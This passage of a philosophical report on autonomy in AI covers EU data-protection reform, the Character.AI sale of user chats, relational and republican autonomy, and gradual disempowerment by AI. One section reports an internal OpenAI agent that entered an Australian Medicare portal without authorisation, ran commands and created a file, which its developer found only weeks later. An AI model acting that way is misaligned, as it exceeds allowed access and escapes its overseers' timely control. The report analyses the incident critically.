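A company that keeps a customer's data in a table can erase it by deleting the row. A language model has no separate row for each person, because its developer trains it by adjusting billions of numerical weights to make it better at predicting text. If the training data included a forum post the applicant once wrote about her debts, the post may have slightly influenced many weights, along with millions of other texts. The developer can delete the post from the training data, but removing its influence on the model may require retraining, at great expense. Developers can also block certain outputs, and researchers are working on ways to make models "unlearn" data, but neither is equivalent to deleting a row.

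Her authority over her post is therefore most useful before training, when she can still keep it out of the training data by objecting. But she may not know then that anyone plans to use it, and she could hardly have imagined such a use when she wrote it years earlier.

What the model does with the post also matters. If a future lender asks a chatbot about her and the chatbot repeats what she wrote, she has lost control over information that could affect her life. If the post only helped the model learn how people write about debt, it will probably never affect her. Under informational self-determination, both are uses of her data that she did not authorise, so the principle is a poor guide to which is worse, though she may reasonably resent the second use too.

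EU governments want to make such training legally easier. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a "Digital Omnibus" that would amend the GDPR, separately from the changes to the AI Act that took effect in July 2026. The member states agreed on their negotiating position on 21 October 2026. White reports in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* that this position would allow sensitive data to be used in AI training under new safeguards and clarify the legal basis for training on personal data.

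The member states kept the existing definition of personal data, rejecting one of the Commission's larger changes. The Commission had wanted to narrow the definition so that information would not necessarily count as personal just because somebody could use it to identify a person. A data broker that replaced the applicant's name with a code might then have been able to sell her records to some buyers without the GDPR applying. The EU's data protection authorities also opposed the change.

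Critics think the compromise still concedes too much. Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, concludes that it would make data easier to use, often at the expense of data protection. The campaign group noyb (*KI*) accused the Irish presidency, which led the negotiations, of putting AI companies' profits above fundamental rights in an earlier draft. The presidency says it aims to reduce costs for businesses and simplify the rules while maintaining the law's goals.

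None of this is law yet, because the European Parliament has not agreed on a position. Its members tabled more than 1,000 amendments on the GDPR and related privacy rules, which noyb graded in its *Ranking*. The talks stopped in early December 2026 after a split within the largest political group, the centre-right EPP, according to *Digital Omnibus*, a report by the Swedish employers' confederation Svenskt Näringsliv. For now, the applicant has the rights in the table above.

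### The sale of Character.AI

People voluntarily tell chatbots things that no bank would ask about. On Character.AI, users talk to invented characters for weeks or months, and the company keeps every exchange, according to TechSpot's *42 state attorneys general move to block Character.AI's sale of user chats*. The company filed for bankruptcy in Delaware in October 2026 and then planned to auction the platform together with its users' data.

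Law360's *AGs Say Character.AI Chats Must Be Protected In Ch. 11 Sale* reports that a group of state attorneys general told the bankruptcy judge that any sale of the Character.AI data had to wait until the court dealt with privacy and the protection of minors. In November, the attorneys general of 41 states and the District of Columbia opposed the sale. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Chat Sale* (2026) summarises their case. The data came from more than 21 million American accounts, including more than 2.1 million that belonged to minors. It included chat histories linked to users' profiles, conversations with characters that posed as therapists and doctors, and the company's risk scores for users it had flagged. The company had told users in its privacy policy that it did not sell personal information.

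The planned sale also left users unable to judge who would receive their secrets. Constantin (2026) reports in *Character.AI ‘promised users they would never sell’ data, AGs say* that the only bidder the company had disclosed was a firm set up a day before Character.AI selected it.

The case shows what informational self-determination adds to the other readings of autonomy. The users controlled their use of the system, since they could stop chatting whenever they liked. Many may also have been clear about what they thought and wanted when they wrote about an illness or a marriage. The sale would change neither. But confiding in one company does not mean agreeing to confide in whoever buys its assets, and a user may have written only because she believed the promise. The chats also describe parents, partners and friends who never opened an account.

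Users may lose little from the sale if the buyer runs the same service under the same rules. Customers of a bookshop, for example, rarely object when a new owner takes over the list of their orders. But a company that bought the archive for its value as data would have a motive to change the rules later.

In early December the company announced, in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), that a buyer had won the auction, subject to the court's approval, and that user data would move with the platform, except for the accounts and data of people under 18. The exception removes the worst part of the plan, but the company still sorted users by age instead of asking them. An adult who described her depression to a "therapist" character had no more say over the sale than before. To respect her authority over the data, the company could have asked every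 adult user for permission and deleted the chats of those who refused or didn't answer. That would probably have left it with much less to sell and less money for its creditors.

### Does control through consent protect anyone?

Such a request would face the old objection that consent puts the work on individuals without protecting them. Someone who uses 60 online services and needs 15 minutes to read each privacy policy would spend 15 hours reading them all once, and companies revise them. Few people will do this, and those who do may still not learn what a company will infer about them or who will own it in five years. Even the European Commission cited "consent fatigue" as a reason for its proposal to reduce cookie banners. A click on "I agree" also lets the company say that the user accepted the risk.

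Better information would not remove the problem. Austin compares the situation to a neighbourhood with three grocery shops, none of which sells fresh fruit or vegetables. Clearer nutritional labels would help residents choose between the shops and products available, but they still couldn't buy fresh produce. Similarly, if every bank in the applicant's town requires the same credit report, a clearer consent form will help her understand the requirement but won't let her avoid it.

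This is a serious objection to consent, but informational self-determination has always included protections that don't depend on it. The 1983 judgment placed duties on the legislator and called for independent data protection officers because citizens can't see what happens to their data. The GDPR likewise requires companies to use data only for specified purposes, collect no more than necessary, keep it accurate and delete it once they no longer need it, whether or not anyone consented. According to the CJEU, Article 22 is a prohibition that applies even if the person affected never invokes it. German law also prohibits calculating a credit score from addresses alone. The applicant doesn't have to read anything to be protected by these rules.

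The reply is convincing about the law but less so about everyday practice, because somebody still has to enforce the duties. OQ complained to the data protection authority in October 2018, and the authority rejected her complaint in June 2020. The EU court answered the German court's questions in December 2023, more than five years after she complained. A person who needs a loan for a workshop can't wait that long. But the ruling now protects other applicants who would never have gone to court, which individual consent could not have done.

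The reply also has a drawback, because the more the law protects people regardless of what they choose, the less it looks like *self*-determination. Austin accepts this shift and compares it to road safety. Speed limits and rules for safe cars apply to everyone, but drivers still decide where to go. Some data rules go further and override the person's own decision. The GDPR generally lets companies use health data if the person explicitly consents, but EU or national law can prohibit that use even with explicit consent. Such a law would stop an applicant in excellent health from showing a bank her medical records to get a cheaper loan.

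If healthy applicants could earn a discount by disclosing their records, most would, and the bank could then infer that those who didn't were probably ill. This is a good reason for a ban that no one can waive. The ban takes a choice away from the healthy applicant, but it does so to let ill applicants keep their illness private rather than to protect her from herself.

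## Do the three meanings reduce to individual self-determination?

The loan applicant could complain that software she can't influence decided her case, that the bank's app rushed her into applying, or that other companies passed on her data without asking. Each time she might say that somebody else is running her life. A critic could conclude that the three meanings of human autonomy are all individual self-determination, a person's effective authority over important matters of her own life, applied to machines, thinking and data.

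If the critic is right, guideline writers could replace the three meanings with a single requirement that developers respect self-determination. But if the meanings are distinct, that requirement would let a company protect only one of human control, self-governance and control over personal data while claiming to protect all three.

### The overlap argument

The following version of the criticism is a reconstruction. Its parts come from different works, whose authors do not combine them in this way.

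1. Control of AI systems matters because it keeps decisions about a person's life with her.
2. Rational self-governance is the capacity she uses to make those decisions.
3. Control over personal data is self-determination applied to information about her.
4. Therefore, all three are aspects of individual self-determination.

A survey of technical research, *Trustworthy AI* (2021), comes close to the premise about control. It starts from the idea that people must "maintain self-determination over themselves" and infers that developers should guarantee human agency and oversight. This inference is easy to accept for users, who should, according to the survey, be able to evaluate a system's output, challenge it and then decide for themselves, but harder to accept for the loan applicant, because someone else oversees the software. The *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* makes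 a similar connection, starting from the danger that an AI application with an unsuitable degree of autonomy can interfere with people's personal freedoms. It concludes that people must be able to supervise the application and switch it off.

To support the premise about self-governance, the critic can cite Subías-Beltrán, Pujol and de Lecuona (2025), who write in *Safeguarding Autonomy* that all theories of autonomy treat the capacity for self-determination as fundamental. In their model, a person first develops the skills she needs to decide for herself. To make a particular decision, she then informs herself, works out her options and chooses between them. This is roughly what rational self-governance involves, though they write less about whether her motives are her own.

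German lawyers called the right at issue in the census judgment "informational self-determination", and Jobin and colleagues classed that right under freedom and autonomy in their review of AI guidelines. Both facts support the premise about data, but a right's name and classification are weak evidence of what it is. Subías-Beltrán and colleagues also connect privacy with autonomy, arguing that privacy protects the formation of a person's identity, and with it her beliefs and desires. But they list privacy alongside justice and transparency, as a separate value on which autonomy depends.

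Even if all three premises are true, they describe different relationships to self-determination. Control of a system is a means to it, self-governance is an ability people use in exercising it, and control over data is supposed to be an instance of it. A piano, a pianist's skill and a performance of a sonata are related to making music in much the same ways, but they are clearly different things. They could all be called "aspects" of making music, but only because that word is so vague.

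### Three things "overlap" can mean

The claim that the readings overlap could mean that they cover many of the same cases, that they share a justification, or that they are the same concept. Each interpretation needs different evidence.

To find out whether the three readings cover the same cases, one could collect incidents in which AI harmed people's autonomy and count how many were problems on all three readings. The share might well be high, because a single piece of software often processes personal data, influences customers and makes decisions about them. But this wouldn't show that the readings mean the same thing. In a common philosophical example, every animal with a heart supposedly also has kidneys, although "has a heart" does not mean "has kidneys".

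Whether the three readings share a justification depends on why each is worth protecting. A shared justification would be important to know about, but it wouldn't make the readings interchangeable, just as smoke alarms can't replace speed limits even though both exist to save lives.

The most ambitious claim is that the readings are the same concept, and it is the easiest to refute. A single possible case that satisfies one reading but not another would be enough, even if it is rare or has never happened.

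### Cases that separate the readings

In the table below, "human control" means that the people responsible for a system can direct and stop it. The first four cases are variants of the loan application.

| Case | Human control | Rational self-governance | Informational self-determination | Individual self-determination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Secret purchase.** A bank secretly buys data about the applicant. An employee checks her score and grants the loan. | Kept | Kept | Lost | Kept over the workshop |
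| **False deadline.** An app that uses no personal data tells every customer that an offer ends in ten minutes. It doesn't. | Kept | Impaired | Kept | Weakened |
| **Locked software.** Software that nobody at the bank can correct or stop grants the loan, using only data the applicant chose to supply. | Lost | Kept | Kept | Kept over the workshop |
| **Husband's signature.** A bank without any AI lends to a married woman only if her husband signs. He refuses. | No AI to control | Kept | Kept | Lost |
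| **Medicare breach.** An OpenAI agent enters an Australian government portal without authorisation. | Lost | Unaffected | Apparently unaffected | Apparently unaffected |

The secret purchase, the false deadline and the locked software each damage autonomy under only one of the three meanings, so the meanings are distinct. Fixing a bank's locked software, for example, would do nothing about the false deadline.

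The critic can reply that the three readings could still be different kinds of self-determination, just as red and blue are both colours even though an object can be red without being blue. This is a good reply, and the table needs its last column to answer it. If human control were a kind of self-determination, losing it would always mean losing some self-determination. But in the locked software case, the applicant gets her loan and opens her workshop, so it is hard to see what authority over her life she has lost.

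If the software had refused her by mistake, nobody could have corrected it, so one might object that she was merely lucky. But she would have been just as dependent on a bank manager who never reconsidered a refusal. In both cases she lacks influence over the lender, and she would still lack it if the manager had perfect control of the software.

The husband's signature, the kind of condition many banks imposed until the 1970s, creates a different problem for the critic. The woman knows what she wants and why, she willingly told the bank everything it asked about her, and no machine is involved. She still can't open the workshop, because someone else can veto it. Individual self-determination therefore includes the opportunity to carry out a decision, which none of the three readings covers. Even a company that satisfied all three could leave people with very little authority over their lives.

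### The breach of the Medicare portal

In the real event described in the table's last row, control failed but, as far as anyone knows, no individual lost a say over her life or her data. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the event from emails and text messages that the Australian government tabled in parliament. OpenAI had asked an internal agent, which lacked the usual safeguards of its public models, to research medical spending. Early on 19 June 2026, the agent tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then turned to a statistics portal that the agency Services Australia runs for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme.

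OpenAI later told Services Australia that the agent had found a way to run commands on the server without a password. The agent read parts of the portal's program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file. In its review, OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had accessed patients' records or other personal information. In SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026), Prime Minister Anthony Albanese similarly described the portal's contents as non-sensitive statistics, such as those on spending, and said investigations were continuing.

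Some security researchers doubted that the agent had hacked anything. Martin (2026), in *Doubts grow over claims OpenAI agent hacked Australian Medicare portal*, reported that the portal's archived code directed visitors to an entry point that required no login, so the agent may have gone where the website sent it. This could matter a great deal in a criminal court, but it makes little difference to whether OpenAI was in control. The company said its models had taken actions it did not intend. Its security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, after reviewing billions of past runs, but the company did not email Services Australia until 10 September. A developer that finds out weeks later what its agent did could not have stopped it at the time. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologised for the unauthorised access and for its handling of the response.

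Albanese called the incident "completely unacceptable" but said its direct implications were minor, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). Similarly, the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident* concludes that the incident mattered more for what it revealed about the country's preparedness than for its immediate effects.

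These judgements are reasonable if it matters that people control AI systems, but they are much harder to explain if only each individual's authority over her own life matters. The breach did not change what any patient could decide about her treatment, her work or, apparently, her medical records.

The critic might answer that the breach matters because another agent might later reach patients' records or alter them, and individuals would then lose a say over important matters. This is plausible, but it makes human control a safeguard for self-determination rather than a form of it. It is also only part of the explanation. If an agent disabled a hospital's ventilators, the main objection would be that patients might die.

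A critic could also answer that the breach was a failure of computer security and had nothing to do with autonomy. This position is consistent, and many people would describe the incident that way. But it implies that writers who use "autonomy" for control over machines have chosen the wrong word, which is a different criticism from saying that they mean self-determination. A third possible answer is that the breach harmed Australia's authority over its own public systems. That authority is a form of collective control, so this answer doesn't support reducing the three meanings to individual self-determination.

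New evidence about the breach could still emerge, since a company's finding of "no evidence" does not prove that nothing happened. If investigators discovered that the agent had copied patients' records, the incident would also be a failure of informational self-determination. This would do little to support the critic's argument, because a possible case is enough to show that two concepts are distinct, and it would still be possible for an agent to read only statistics.

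Services Australia has also faced the opposite problem, in which officials kept control of a system but clients did not control their data. The Australian National Audit Office (ANAO) notes that the agency holds data on about 27.5 million Australians. Earlier audits and a public inquiry into the Robodebt scheme had raised concerns about how it managed clients' information and whether it complied with the Privacy Act. Under Robodebt, the government matched welfare recipients' records with tax data and automatically demanded repayment of supposed debts. Officials had chosen to match the data and could have stopped. Some of the inquiry's findings concerned the repeated, large exchanges of personal information between the welfare department and the tax office.

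### How far a shared justification goes

The critic's claim that the readings share a justification is stronger. *Personal Data as a Human Right* (2026) uses human dignity to justify demands that belong to all three. People should have the final say in decisions such as credit approval, or at least review them. Companies should not use manipulative targeting without consent. Nobody should have to give up their privacy to get basic services.

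Dignity, however, is a broader idea than self-determination. Nurses who mock a patient who will never regain consciousness violate her dignity, although she can no longer make decisions. The paper also rejects the forced exchange of privacy for services out of respect for autonomy, but bans manipulative targeting under the principle of doing no harm. An author can therefore derive several demands from dignity without thinking that they all protect the same thing.

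*Autonomy, Agency, and Responsibility* offers the critic a more precise model. It distinguishes psychological autonomy, which concerns how a person's choices relate to her own motives and history, from personal autonomy, which concerns her social position, her relationships and the options she has. The chapter accepts that the two conceptions differ, but argues that this matters less than the fact that both can support similar social, moral, political and legal claims.

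The chapter does not discuss control of machines in this connection, so the critic has to extend the point to all three readings. The extension works well for some claims, such as the applicant's demand for an explanation of her credit score. An explanation would help the bank's employee notice that the score is wrong. It would also help the applicant decide whether to save for another year or look for a partner, and tell her which of her data the bank had used, so that she could correct an error. A duty to explain would therefore serve all three readings, and in each case a good reason for it is that the applicant should be able to run her own life.

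The reduction works less well in other cases, because each meaning also has justifications that have nothing to do with self-determination. A woman with advanced dementia may no longer be able to decide anything important about her life, but her hospital still shouldn't sell her medical records. The reasons include confidentiality, respect and the risk that someone will exploit her. People also want human control for reasons unrelated to self-determination. Passengers want a pilot who can override the autopilot because they don't want to crash, and few would give autonomy as a reason.

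The readings can also fail separately, even when they share a justification. The applicant's interest in running her own life is a reason both to remove the false deadline and to stop secretly buying her data, but the bank can't tell from this whether it has done either.

### Which sense of self-determination?

The critic's conclusion also depends on what "self-determination" means. In a 2014 essay, the philosopher Catriona Mackenzie uses the term for only one of three dimensions of autonomy. In her sense, people have self-determination if they have the freedom and opportunities to make and carry out choices that matter to their lives. The second dimension, self-governance, is having the skills and capacities to make choices that express one's own values. The third, self-authorization, is regarding oneself as entitled to make such choices and to answer for them, which partly depends on whether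 others treat one that way.

Self-determination in this sense is largely about a person's circumstances, and self-governance about the person herself, much as agency differs from authenticity and competence. Someone can have either without the other. The woman who needs her husband's signature governs herself well but has little self-determination. A rich gambler who hates his habit has plenty of opportunities but lacks the self-governance to use them.

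If "self-determination" has Mackenzie's narrow meaning, rational self-governance is not an aspect of it, and the critic's argument fails at its second premise. If the word is broad enough to include self-governance, it means about the same as "autonomy", and the critic has shown only the undisputed point that three readings of autonomy are all about autonomy.

Many authors use "self-determination" broadly. Laitinen and Sahlgren (2021), in *AI Systems and Respect for Human Autonomy*, treat self-rule, self-governance and self-determination as three names for the essence of autonomy. Subías-Beltrán and colleagues seem to do the same when they write that every theory gives self-determination a fundamental place. Their remark supports the critic less than it appears to, because a theorist of Mackenzie's kind and a follower of Frankfurt could both accept it while disagreeing about what it means.

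The critic can reasonably reply to the dilemma that the conclusion has some content even in the broad sense, because it requires that an *individual* have authority over *her own* life. This excludes some things that people call autonomy, such as a bank's authority over its software or humanity's authority over machines in general. It is a useful correction to the human control reading, because "humans" is ambiguous there. But it also changes that reading, so the critic can't claim that this is what people who used it meant all along.

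The three readings also fail to address Mackenzie's third dimension directly. After several refusals, an applicant may come to believe that people from her background do not run businesses, and stop trying. Laitinen and Sahlgren describe the same process in discussing self-respect. A person who keeps hearing that she is incapable because of her group may end up believing it. They add that technology can contribute, for example when search engines reinforce racial stereotypes. Rational self-governance comes closest to covering this, since such a belief distorts reflection, but an auditor who looked only for manipulation or lost skills would probably miss it.

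### Is control over data a part of autonomy or a condition for it?

Laitinen and Sahlgren's model also challenges the premise about data. They distinguish what autonomy consists of from what it requires. Autonomy consists of a person's capacity for self-determination, the duties this capacity gives others, the respect she receives, her self-respect, and her exercise of the capacity. It requires resources, which may be material, economic, legal, cultural or informational. They compare these resources to oxygen. People need oxygen to live, and therefore to be autonomous, but access to it is not an aspect of autonomy.

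They place privacy, including control over one's personal information, among the informational resources. The applicant needs some control over her data because people can't think and act freely when others constantly watch and interfere with them. On this view, that control is a condition of her self-determination, not a part of it as the critic claims.

The model has no separate dimension for control of AI systems. Laitinen and Sahlgren discuss delegation, and they quote with approval the idea that people should keep the power to decide which decisions to take, but this is a person's power over their own decisions. An employee's power to stop the bank's software could matter in the model only through its effects on the applicant, for instance if stopping the software gave her access to money she needs.

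Some of what Laitinen and Sahlgren write about data, however, helps the critic. They call "informational self-governance" a specific way of exercising autonomy, in which a person governs how she appears in digital records. Their example is social categories that depend on how people identify themselves, as gender does on some theories. If a platform's form offers no category that fits someone, she can't present herself as who she is. They also count people's control over their data as one way a system can respect autonomy directly.

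These statements are consistent if control over data is part of self-determination in some cases and a condition for it in others. When a woman chooses the name and description that a professional network shows for her, she is deciding something about her own life, and the choice would matter to her even if nothing else depended on it. When she wants to stop a broker from selling her repayment record, she mostly wants to protect other things, such as her chance of a loan.

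The critic could insist that the repayment record is also an important matter of her own life. But informational self-determination covers far more than important matters, including the fact that she bought tea on Tuesday. Whether a restriction violates someone's autonomy, by contrast, depends on how much the restricted activity matters in a human life. Laitinen and Sahlgren show this with an example from the philosopher Charles Taylor. A law that restricts someone's religion violates her autonomy, but a red traffic light hardly does, although both stop her from doing something.

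The German court covered even trivial facts because computers can combine them, which supports Laitinen and Sahlgren's view. If the record of the tea needs protection only because of what someone might later infer from it and do with it, then control over that record protects self-determination but is not itself self-determination. The third premise is therefore false for most personal data, though true for some.

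### Gartner's three kinds of autonomy

A different threefold classification seems at first to prove the critic wrong. Gartner (2023), in *Influenceable Autonomy and Predictable Freedom in the IoE*, a doctoral thesis on law and technology, complains that people who regret a loss of autonomy disagree about what they have lost. Gartner therefore divides autonomy into intrinsic, relational and informational autonomy. Intrinsic autonomy concerns conflicts among a person's mental states and how outsiders can insert new ones. Relational autonomy concerns factual, normative and societal constraints on what a person can do.

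Informational autonomy here concerns the information a person receives, rather than control over her personal data. Gartner also calls it "transparency-related", and the thesis analyses it in terms of whether information is true and available. A bank that hides the real cost of a loan restricts the applicant's informational autonomy in this sense, whereas a bank that buys her shopping history violates her informational self-determination. The thesis covers privacy in a separate chapter and, much like Laitinen and Sahlgren, discusses it as a prerequisite to autonomy.

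Two of Gartner's three categories belong to what this report calls rational self-governance. Intrinsic autonomy is close to authenticity, and informational autonomy resembles the adequate information that many philosophers count as part of competence. None of Gartner's categories is control of machines, so they do not match the three readings.

Gartner's classification also has a practical purpose, which is to identify different constraints on autonomy so that people can develop suitable countermeasures. Doctors similarly sort diseases by the organ they affect, although every disease is a loss of health. A critic could accept all of Gartner's categories and still maintain that they are kinds of one thing.

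### What happens when authors merge the readings

Some authors bring the meanings together by widening one of them. Xie and Cullen argue that human oversight extends beyond checkpoints in a technical process. Because people's clicks, consent and even silence influence how AI systems develop, Xie and Cullen count shaping these conditions as oversight too. On this account, someone oversees AI when she refuses to share her data or stops to reflect before accepting a chatbot's advice.

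The proposal draws attention to people who have no official supervisory role but whose behaviour does affect the systems they use. But it would also let the bank say that the applicant took part in overseeing its software when she clicked "I agree". She couldn't see her score, correct it or stop anyone from using it, so she didn't oversee the software in the ordinary sense of the word. If "oversight" includes both what she did and what the employee can do, writers will need another word to distinguish them.

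Merging the three meanings under any single term carries this risk. A company that has to report on "self-determination" can choose the evidence that suits it. It might present a privacy menu, a stop button or a survey in which customers say they feel in charge, and each would be evidence of autonomy in one sense.

### What is left of the criticism

The three meanings are not one concept, because each can be satisfied while another is not. They probably cover many of the same cases in credit scoring, recommender systems and personal assistants, but none of the works above counts such cases, and the overlap may depend on how companies build their products. For example, a lender could process all its customers' data on their own phones, where the lender can't access it, and still mislead them with a false deadline.

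The claim about justification holds in a limited form. Where an AI system affects important matters in someone's life, her authority over those matters is a good reason to protect her judgement and to give her rights over her data. It is also a good reason for human control, if she has that control or it gives her some influence. The employee's power to override the software contributes to the applicant's self-determination if she can contest her score and the employee then has to reconsider it, but it contributes very little if the employee never hears from her, however well the override works.

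The critic can therefore fairly ask anyone who defends oversight in the name of autonomy whose decisions the oversight protects. In the case of the Medicare portal, the defender may not be able to point convincingly to any individuals. OpenAI should still have kept its agent out of the portal, for reasons of security and public authority that would hold even if no individual's autonomy had been at risk.

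## Groups, relationships and power

A person can't decide alone where a road goes, what a school teaches or how high taxes are, so individual self-determination leaves out some decisions that shape her life. Some critics say writers on AI overlook these shared decisions when they treat autonomy as something each person has separately. Others say these writers neglect what relationships contribute to autonomy and what people lose when someone has unchecked power over them.

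### A town that still votes

Collective self-determination is the authority of a group or people to decide its common affairs. The group needs a procedure for deciding, such as an election or an assembly, and the procedure has to affect what happens. If it no longer does, the group loses its authority, even if nobody interferes with any member's private life.

Suppose a town of 30,000 people buys AI software to plan its budget, roads and schools. The first plans are good, and the council adopts them. Ten years later it adopts every plan unchanged, because the officials who could have written an alternative have retired. The council could legally stop using the software, but it would then have no budget. The town still holds elections, but whoever wins will close the same school. The residents choose their jobs, friends and hobbies as freely as before. Nobody manipulates them, and the software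 uses no personal data.

The residents have together lost all their authority over the budget, but each has lost only a very small chance of deciding anything. Suppose that 20,000 other people vote in an election between two candidates. A resident's own vote decides the result only if the others split evenly. If each of the others voted by tossing a coin, the chance of an even split would be about 1 in 180. In a real election, where one side is usually ahead, it would be far lower.

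*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a scenario in which a country's politicians still pass the laws but rely on AI systems to work out which laws to pass, how to write them and even what the existing law is. Citizens can still vote, but the important decisions no longer depend on them or on the politicians.

AI need not have this effect. *Trustworthy AI and Democracy* (Mentxaka, Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues, 2026) defines democracy as arrangements that give citizens meaningful agency in collective decisions. It says AI could help by summarising thousands of comments from citizens, translating between languages and identifying points of agreement. If the town's software had produced three budgets and explained what the town would give up under each, the residents might have gained authority.

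### Persuaded voters and thirsty data centres

*The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024), a report by Iason Gabriel and colleagues, warns that assistants could diminish communities' "collective agency, decision-making power and collective self-determination" if they heavily influenced public opinion or mediated democratic processes. The report lists this danger under "self-actualisation harms", which it defines as obstacles to a person's pursuit of a fulfilling life.

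The harm to a community can be large even when the effect on individuals is small. Suppose a candidate would have won a town election by 51% to 49%, but a widely used assistant persuades 2 in every 100 voters to switch to the other candidate. That candidate now wins by the same margin, although 98% of voters voted as they would have anyway. If the assistant gave the other 2% good arguments, this may be ordinary democratic persuasion. If its developer secretly designed it to favour one side, the developer has chosen the town's government, and a study of typical users would probably miss it.

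In *Struggling with generative AI*, Mollen (2025) considers the people affected by how companies build AI as well as those who use it. Mollen uses "digital self-determination" to mean the efforts of individuals and groups to govern themselves in relation to digital technology, and proposes studying these efforts as ongoing conflicts in particular places. The examples include artists who sue over training data, poorly paid workers who label that data, and governments that worry about depending on a few American companies. In drought-stricken regions, activists and Indigenous communities are fighting the construction of large data centres that could endanger their water supply.

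The three readings of autonomy do not cover the data centres. A villager who opposes one may never have used AI, and there may be no AI system that judges her, influences her or holds data about her. Her autonomy can still be at stake, as well as her water supply. If the company replaced every litre it used but built the data centre against the village's vote, the villagers could still object that someone else had decided what happened to their land.

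Some of Mollen's other examples are less convincing. A record company that sues an AI developer over copyright is mainly defending its property. If that is a struggle for autonomy, most commercial lawsuits are too.

### Relationships as causes and as parts of autonomy

Alfrink (2025), in *Designing Artificial Intelligence for Autonomy*, makes five objections to common accounts of autonomy in AI. Alfrink argues that these accounts emphasise individuals over groups, treat one understanding of autonomy as valid everywhere, and overlook how calling computers autonomous may change people's idea of their own autonomy. Alfrink also argues that designers who start from abstract norms fail to involve the people concerned, and that the majority's idea of autonomy can crowd out others.

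Alfrink supports the first objection by pointing out that people's capacity to govern themselves also depends on the institutions and social norms around them. This is true, but it shows only what individuals need, not that a group has an autonomy of its own, as the town did. Alfrink's design principles include "support for collective autonomy" but don't specify whether designers should support the social conditions that individuals need or the autonomy of the group itself.

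Relational autonomy is the view that a person's autonomy depends on her relationships and social position. Feminist philosophers developed it because they rejected the ideal of the self-sufficient "self-made man", according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Perspectives on Autonomy*. *Reconsidering Relational Autonomy* (Baumann 2008) distinguishes causal accounts, on which relationships and surroundings help people develop and exercise autonomy, from constitutive accounts, on which a person's surroundings or social standing are part of her autonomy itself.

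An example from the philosopher Paul Benson shows how a relationship can damage a person's autonomy. A doctor treats his excitable, imaginative wife as mentally unstable. She trusts both him and medicine, so she comes to doubt her own worth and competence, although she can reason as well as ever. On a causal account, the husband's behaviour harms her autonomy by destroying the self-trust she needs to run her life, so she would have kept her autonomy if she had kept her confidence.

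Marina Oshana gives a constitutive account. Her "angel of the house" is content with a life she has no power to change. Oshana also discusses a feudal serf, who might be clear-headed and satisfied with his life even though the lord of the manor controls its ordinary course. For Oshana, the serf lacks autonomy because of his position under the lord, whatever effect the lord's control has on his mind.

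The two accounts require different evidence about AI. Suppose a bank's software refuses the loan applicant and no employee will listen to her objections. On a constitutive account, this can already count as a loss of autonomy, because she has no standing to challenge a decision about her own life. A causal account also requires evidence of how the experience affects her, for instance whether she stops making plans. Hardly anyone disputes that relationships affect autonomy, so designers can act on the causal claim without settling the constitutive one.

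### Power that nobody uses

Oshana's serf has a lord who gives orders, but in the republican tradition of political philosophy (unrelated to the American party), a person can be unfree even if no orders ever come. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on republicanism associates the modern version with Quentin Skinner and Philip Pettit, who understand political freedom as non-domination, or independence from arbitrary power. Pettit (2024), in *Republican Freedom in Choice, Person and Society*, describes it as "not being subject to the will of another, even a benevolent other".

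A slave whose kind master lets him do as he likes is free only in the sense that nobody interferes with him. The master could still sell him at any time, so he has to watch the master's moods and keep his goodwill. An older Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry describes the free person, by contrast, as someone who can look others in the eye without fear or deference.

This idea changes how we judge the case of the locked software, which granted the applicant her loan but which nobody at the bank could correct. She kept her authority over the workshop, but a republican would say she was dominated, even though she got the money, if the bank could have refused her on a whim without answering to anyone. A right to contest the decision would help, as would having other lenders, but replacing the software with a manager who had the same power would not.

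Non-domination also applies to companies that have not yet done anything wrong. If millions of people rely on one assistant for advice about money and health, its developer could change that advice for all of them overnight. An assessment of manipulation alone would find nothing until the developer did so.

It is hard to decide which kinds of possible interference make a person unfree. Any five strangers could overpower a person walking home, and if that alone made her unfree, nobody would be free. Republican theorists can reply that the law checks the strangers, even though it can't make an attack impossible. But someone then has to judge how strong a check must be, which is much less clear for an AI developer with customers in a hundred countries than for strangers on a street with police.

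### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit and colleagues argue that people could lose one of their most important checks on power without any AI system trying to seize it. Economies, cultures and states now broadly serve people's interests, though imperfectly. People keep them doing so partly through explicit means, such as voting and choosing what to buy, and partly by being needed. Companies need customers and workers. In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of GDP and pay for labour about 60%. Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, any of whom can refuse to cooperate.

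If AI replaced people in most of these roles, institutions would have less reason to serve them. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to states that rely on oil revenue, which are less responsive to citizens because they don't depend on taxing them. The comparison is helpful but not decisive, since Norway has stayed democratic despite its oil. However, Norway had strong institutions before it found oil, and most Norwegians still work and pay taxes.

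Kulveit and colleagues point out that the obvious remedy, taxing the profits from AI and distributing the money, could make matters worse in another way, because citizens would depend on payments from a government that no longer needed their taxes. In republican terms, people could be comfortable but live at the state's mercy. Kulveit and colleagues distinguish this "relative" disempowerment, in which people may be richer than ever, from "absolute" disempowerment, in which they struggle to meet basic needs.

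Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that such scenarios treat people as onlookers. The scenarios include feedback that makes the problem worse but little that would slow it down, such as strikes, protests and new political movements. English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and American screenwriters more recently went on strike for rules on AI. Jedlička also doubts that disempowerment would be uniform worldwide, because the European Union, with its tradition of protecting workers, may adopt AI differently from the United States or China.

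This is a good reason to expect conflict, but not necessarily to expect that people would win. Jedlička concedes that the machine-breakers' direct impact was often short-lived. Kulveit and colleagues also anticipate resistance, but fear that states with AI-run police and surveillance could prevent it. Differences between countries may not last either, since those that limited AI to protect their citizens' influence might fall behind those that didn't. Who is right therefore depends largely on whether people organise while institutions still need them.

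### From many losses to a loss for humanity

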